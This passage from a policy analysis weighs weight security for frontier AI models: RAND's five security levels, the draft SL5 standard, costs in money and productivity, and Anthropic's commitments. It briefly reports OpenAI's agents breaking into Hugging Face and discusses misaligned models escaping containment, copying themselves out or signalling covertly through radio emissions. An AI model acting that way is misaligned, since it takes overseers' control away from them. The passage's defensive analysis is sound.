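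The claim that competition deters developers from withholding a finished model for several weeks is *contradicted*. Anthropic withheld a model that its own policy allowed it to sell, and OpenAI did so twice in two months while rivals were launching competitive models. The evidence is weaker for harder cases, because Anthropic was ahead and short of chips, and OpenAI was protecting its reputation after a scandal the first time and its customers from a deceptive product the second. No developer in a close race, with chips to spare, has yet withheld a model for months to protect only third parties.

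The evidence that competition leads companies to keep using withheld models internally is *inferred*. It rests on Anthropic's warning to investors about what would happen if the company failed to use AI to improve AI. A monopolist would also want its best model to help its researchers, but it would lose less by waiting until it was sure the model was safe.

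## Securing model weights against the strongest attackers

A developer that withholds a model controls it only until someone else copies its weights. To keep criminals from doing so, a company mainly needs to hire a good security team, but keeping out a major intelligence agency would change how its researchers work, what it builds and whom it employs.

### How thieves could take the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 methods that attackers could use to steal weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. A theft usually combines several methods. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, a hacker exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's password, and used it to reach sensitive company material. Someone stealing a model this way would need the password of a person who can read the weights,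 and would then have to move the file out unnoticed.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps the defender. An engineer can't memorize them as they could the model's design. Other methods of attack are harder to guard against. A spy can apply for a job at the company, and a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Well-equipped states can also work out what a machine is processing from the radio waves it gives off.

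Someone who steals a model's weights needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added controls | Independent layers of defense |
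|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few closely watched stores for the weights, software that lets staff use them but makes copying hard, several people's approval for sensitive access | 2 |
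| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while chips are using the weights, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network except for serving customers, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top secret material | 8 |

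Defending against stronger attackers takes more layers of security because those attackers hold more unpublished software flaws. A company can rely on a second layer against a group with two such flaws, but a group with fifty might get through both layers.

A hardware limit on outgoing data is one of the simplest SL4 controls, and how much it hampers legitimate work depends on what the model is used for. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and a device on the only outgoing cable allows 1 megabyte a second, stealing them would take 23 days. The same cable could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team. But a developer serving customers 10 million tokens a second would need a limit 40 times higher, and a thief could then steal the weights in 14 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some called it incredibly useful and others called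 it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, and both could be right about different uses.

### What stricter security takes from researchers

RAND warns that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the frontier developers, gives the most detailed account of such compromises at SL5. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections, where "weight enclaves" would hold the few systems that need the weights themselves.

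The draft bans interactive coding in an enclave, so researchers could not write a line of code, run it and adjust it as programmers normally do. The company would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before running it there. These rules would slow safety research too, because interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights. To limit the slowdown, the draft lets AI models run their own experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, without full human review of the code.

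Fewer people could work with the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. Under the draft, only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. Embedded outside evaluators would presumably need the same vetting or a constant escort.

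The buildings and machines would also have to change. Protected areas would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Metal enclosures around the most sensitive racks would cut radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Current chips also lack adequate protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to protect their memory, and chipmakers do not design commercial chips to withstand physical attack. A developer has to request better security features years ahead, before the chipmaker finishes the design.

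Finally, the rules limit where a developer can train. Each enclave must stay in one facility, and any transfer above its data limit must be carried on encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several sites must keep the copies synchronized by exchanging updates, which can be as large as the weights. A single 2-terabyte exchange would take 23 days over the 1-megabyte-per-second cable. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying disks between sites once a day, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible.

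Monitoring that detects intruders in ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data center, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A company that suspects a break-in also has to weigh isolating the machines against losing computing time.

### Money, years and lost productivity

RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each security level but gives no budget. The best published figure is for a much lower standard, Anthropic's ASL-3, which aims to stop most attackers but not states that target the company. Anthropic expected it to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. At a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff who each cost $1 million a year, that would be $250 million to $500 million a year. The added cost of safety would be lower, since any company that size needs a security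 team anyway.

Stricter security could cost more in buildings than in staff. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, so each 1 percent increase in their price would add $6.3 billion over the life of the contracts.

Lost productivity is probably the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. The slowdowns in the table are invented. The table also assumes that the pace of research sets launch dates and that each week of delay defers $0.4 billion, as Anthropic's growth in mid-2026 suggests.

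| Slowdown in research | Time lost after one year | Revenue deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 weeks | $1.0 billion |
| 10 percent | 5.2 weeks | $2.1 billion |
| 25 percent | 13 weeks | $5.2 billion |

This delay keeps growing, unlike a pause, which ends. With a 10 percent slowdown, the developer would be more than ten weeks behind after two years, about the gap between Astra and its successor. But a company whose research is limited by chips rather than staff might lose much less time.

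Estimates of the time needed vary with the goal. RAND thought in 2024 that the hardest measures might take about five years. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that could be built today with proven technology, using one-way data links and strict separation between systems. But the facility would only run already trained models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, not for a company's everyday research.

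### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish their RAND security level. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. This is one informed person's estimate and is now a year and a half old. The standards for these levels are also unfinished. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft.

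Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, and state hackers who attack indiscriminately. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. The standard also covers attacks by employees, but Anthropic reduced that protection on May 14, 2025, eight days before announcing that it had activated the safeguards.

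Until then, Anthropic's standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which the policy defines as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, so Anthropic's standard is weaker on this point.

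Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger the standard addressed. For biological and chemical weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. For automated AI research, it feared that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which would not require a theft.

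The argument about sabotage is sound, because securing the weights does little to stop a model that the company itself is running. The argument about weapons is weaker. An employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch it as it could a jailbreak. Meta's language model leaked onto the internet in 2023, and nobody could take it back. Anthropic may still have been right that such a theft was unlikely.

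### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for all developers when models can either replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons or automate the work of top research teams. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in the first case and "moonshot" security research in the second. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further, requiring at least security against theft by state-level attackers if models could dramatically speed up AI development.

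The moonshot work has produced prototypes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, which would show how much productivity the company would lose by working that way. A second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly swap or alter them.

In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the research environment from May 15 to September 30. It wanted to use the same resources for ordinary improvements across its systems, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks could work within a year or two. By October it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had done little work on physical security to match, and it had published no figure for lost productivity.

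Security may lag behind AI capabilities. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and says the industry should have roughly SL4 security by then. But its target for completing a strong majority of its own planned improvements is July 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, by default, the industry will automate AI research before it reaches SL5.

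### Competition, technology or government

A developer might fall short of the recommended security because the technology does not exist, because only a government can supply what is missing, or because slowing down would help its rivals. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Developers lack some of the technology they need to secure their weights, and they don't use every control already available. No one can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, for example, and chips that fully protect their own memory are still in development. But a company could cut the number of people with access to its weights, ban personal devices near them or vet its investors without inventing anything.

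If developers depended on government help, the security gap would be widest in areas such as staff vetting, and it would shrink once officials helped. Thiergart and colleagues say that private background checks may not be enough against the strongest states, and that companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort for this reason. A developer with no competitors would also need this help.

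If competition were the obstacle, developers would skip feasible controls that slow research, but would accept them if rivals had to do the same. Anthropic's policy fits this prediction. In it, Anthropic recommends SL4 to everyone and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally because of the collective action problem. It also says that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", although that remark is not specifically about security.

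Anthropic has emphasized the technical and government explanations, citing RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 is not yet possible and will probably need state help. That judgment explains why no company promises SL5, but not why Anthropic won't promise SL4, which RAND did not call impossible.

The delay to the moonshot work is poor evidence that competition deterred it, because the resources went to other security projects. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next. Some developers may also doubt that SL4 is worth having. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 controls would stop every attacker to those who thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

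### Security as a competitive asset

Competition should also push developers to improve security, since a stolen model could end up in a competitor's hands. RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models. That motive is strongest up to SL3, where the attackers include industrial spies and criminals who might sell what they steal. Most SL3 controls also leave researchers fairly free to work.

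A developer's commercial motive weakens at SL4. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion in sales, and SL4 would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. The protection would be worth $0.8 billion a year to the company. If revenue lost to delays were never recovered, SL4 would pay for itself only by delaying the company less than two weeks a year, a slowdown of about 4 percent. If the theft would also do $100 billion of harm to other people, the protection would be worth $8.8 billion a year in all, but the company would still consider only its own $0.8 billion.

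State attackers are also likely to do more of their damage to people other than the developer. An intelligence agency may want a model for hacking or weapons research, which takes no customers from the developer. A stolen copy loses commercial value when a successor comes out, perhaps ten weeks later, but it stays useful to an attacker for much longer. Developers still have some commercial motive to keep states out, because a state could give the weights to one of its own companies. That motive probably stops being enough to justify the cost of security somewhere between SL3 and SL4.

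An agreement among developers and governments could reduce the cost of security as well as share it. Anthropic would match its security to the strongest plausible thieves outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime", because members would not need to treat one another as threats. Criminals and states that stayed out would still be a danger.

### Stopping thieves and containing models

Weight security keeps other people from copying a model, while containment keeps the model from doing things its developer has not allowed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone stealing the weights. A company could also contain its agents perfectly and still lose the weights to a bribed employee.

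Some security controls guard against both hackers and misaligned models. Disconnecting a network from the outside blocks hackers and also keeps an AI agent from escaping, and a limit on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, and suggest that an advanced one might even send hidden messages by varying its computer's radio emissions. But their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models.

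Developers have recently had more reason to pay for containment. OpenAI isolated its research systems in 2026, at "great cost", in response to its own agents. Some of that work also makes theft harder, so moving from there to SL4 may cost less than starting from nothing.

### How large the cost is, and whether rivals explain the gap

Security at about the ASL-3 level costs a leading developer perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year. The claim that competition deters it is *contradicted*, because Anthropic adopted it unilaterally and called the cost reasonable. In November 2026, Anthropic also decided to delay training by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. This shows that a developer can make larger sacrifices even in a close race, though Anthropic did not say how much of the delay was for protecting weights.

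The timing is the only basis for inferring that competition played a part in the May 2025 insider exclusion. Anthropic's stated reasons concern the likely routes to harm, and the record does not mention a rival.

SL4 could cost billions of dollars a year if it slowed research by a tenth, and much less if developers found ways to keep their researchers productive. Anthropic refused to promise SL4 on its own and gave the collective action problem as its reason, so competition's role in that decision is *documented*. That competition has kept developers from putting SL4 controls in place is only *inferred* from the number of controls they could adopt without new technology or government help.

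Nobody has a reliable estimate of what SL5 would cost a company that also trains models and serves customers. Competition is *not shown* to have prevented companies from reaching SL5, since even a monopolist would lack suitable chips and adequate vetting. That grade would change if an SL5 facility were ready and a developer refused to move its most dangerous internal models into it, citing its rivals as the reason.
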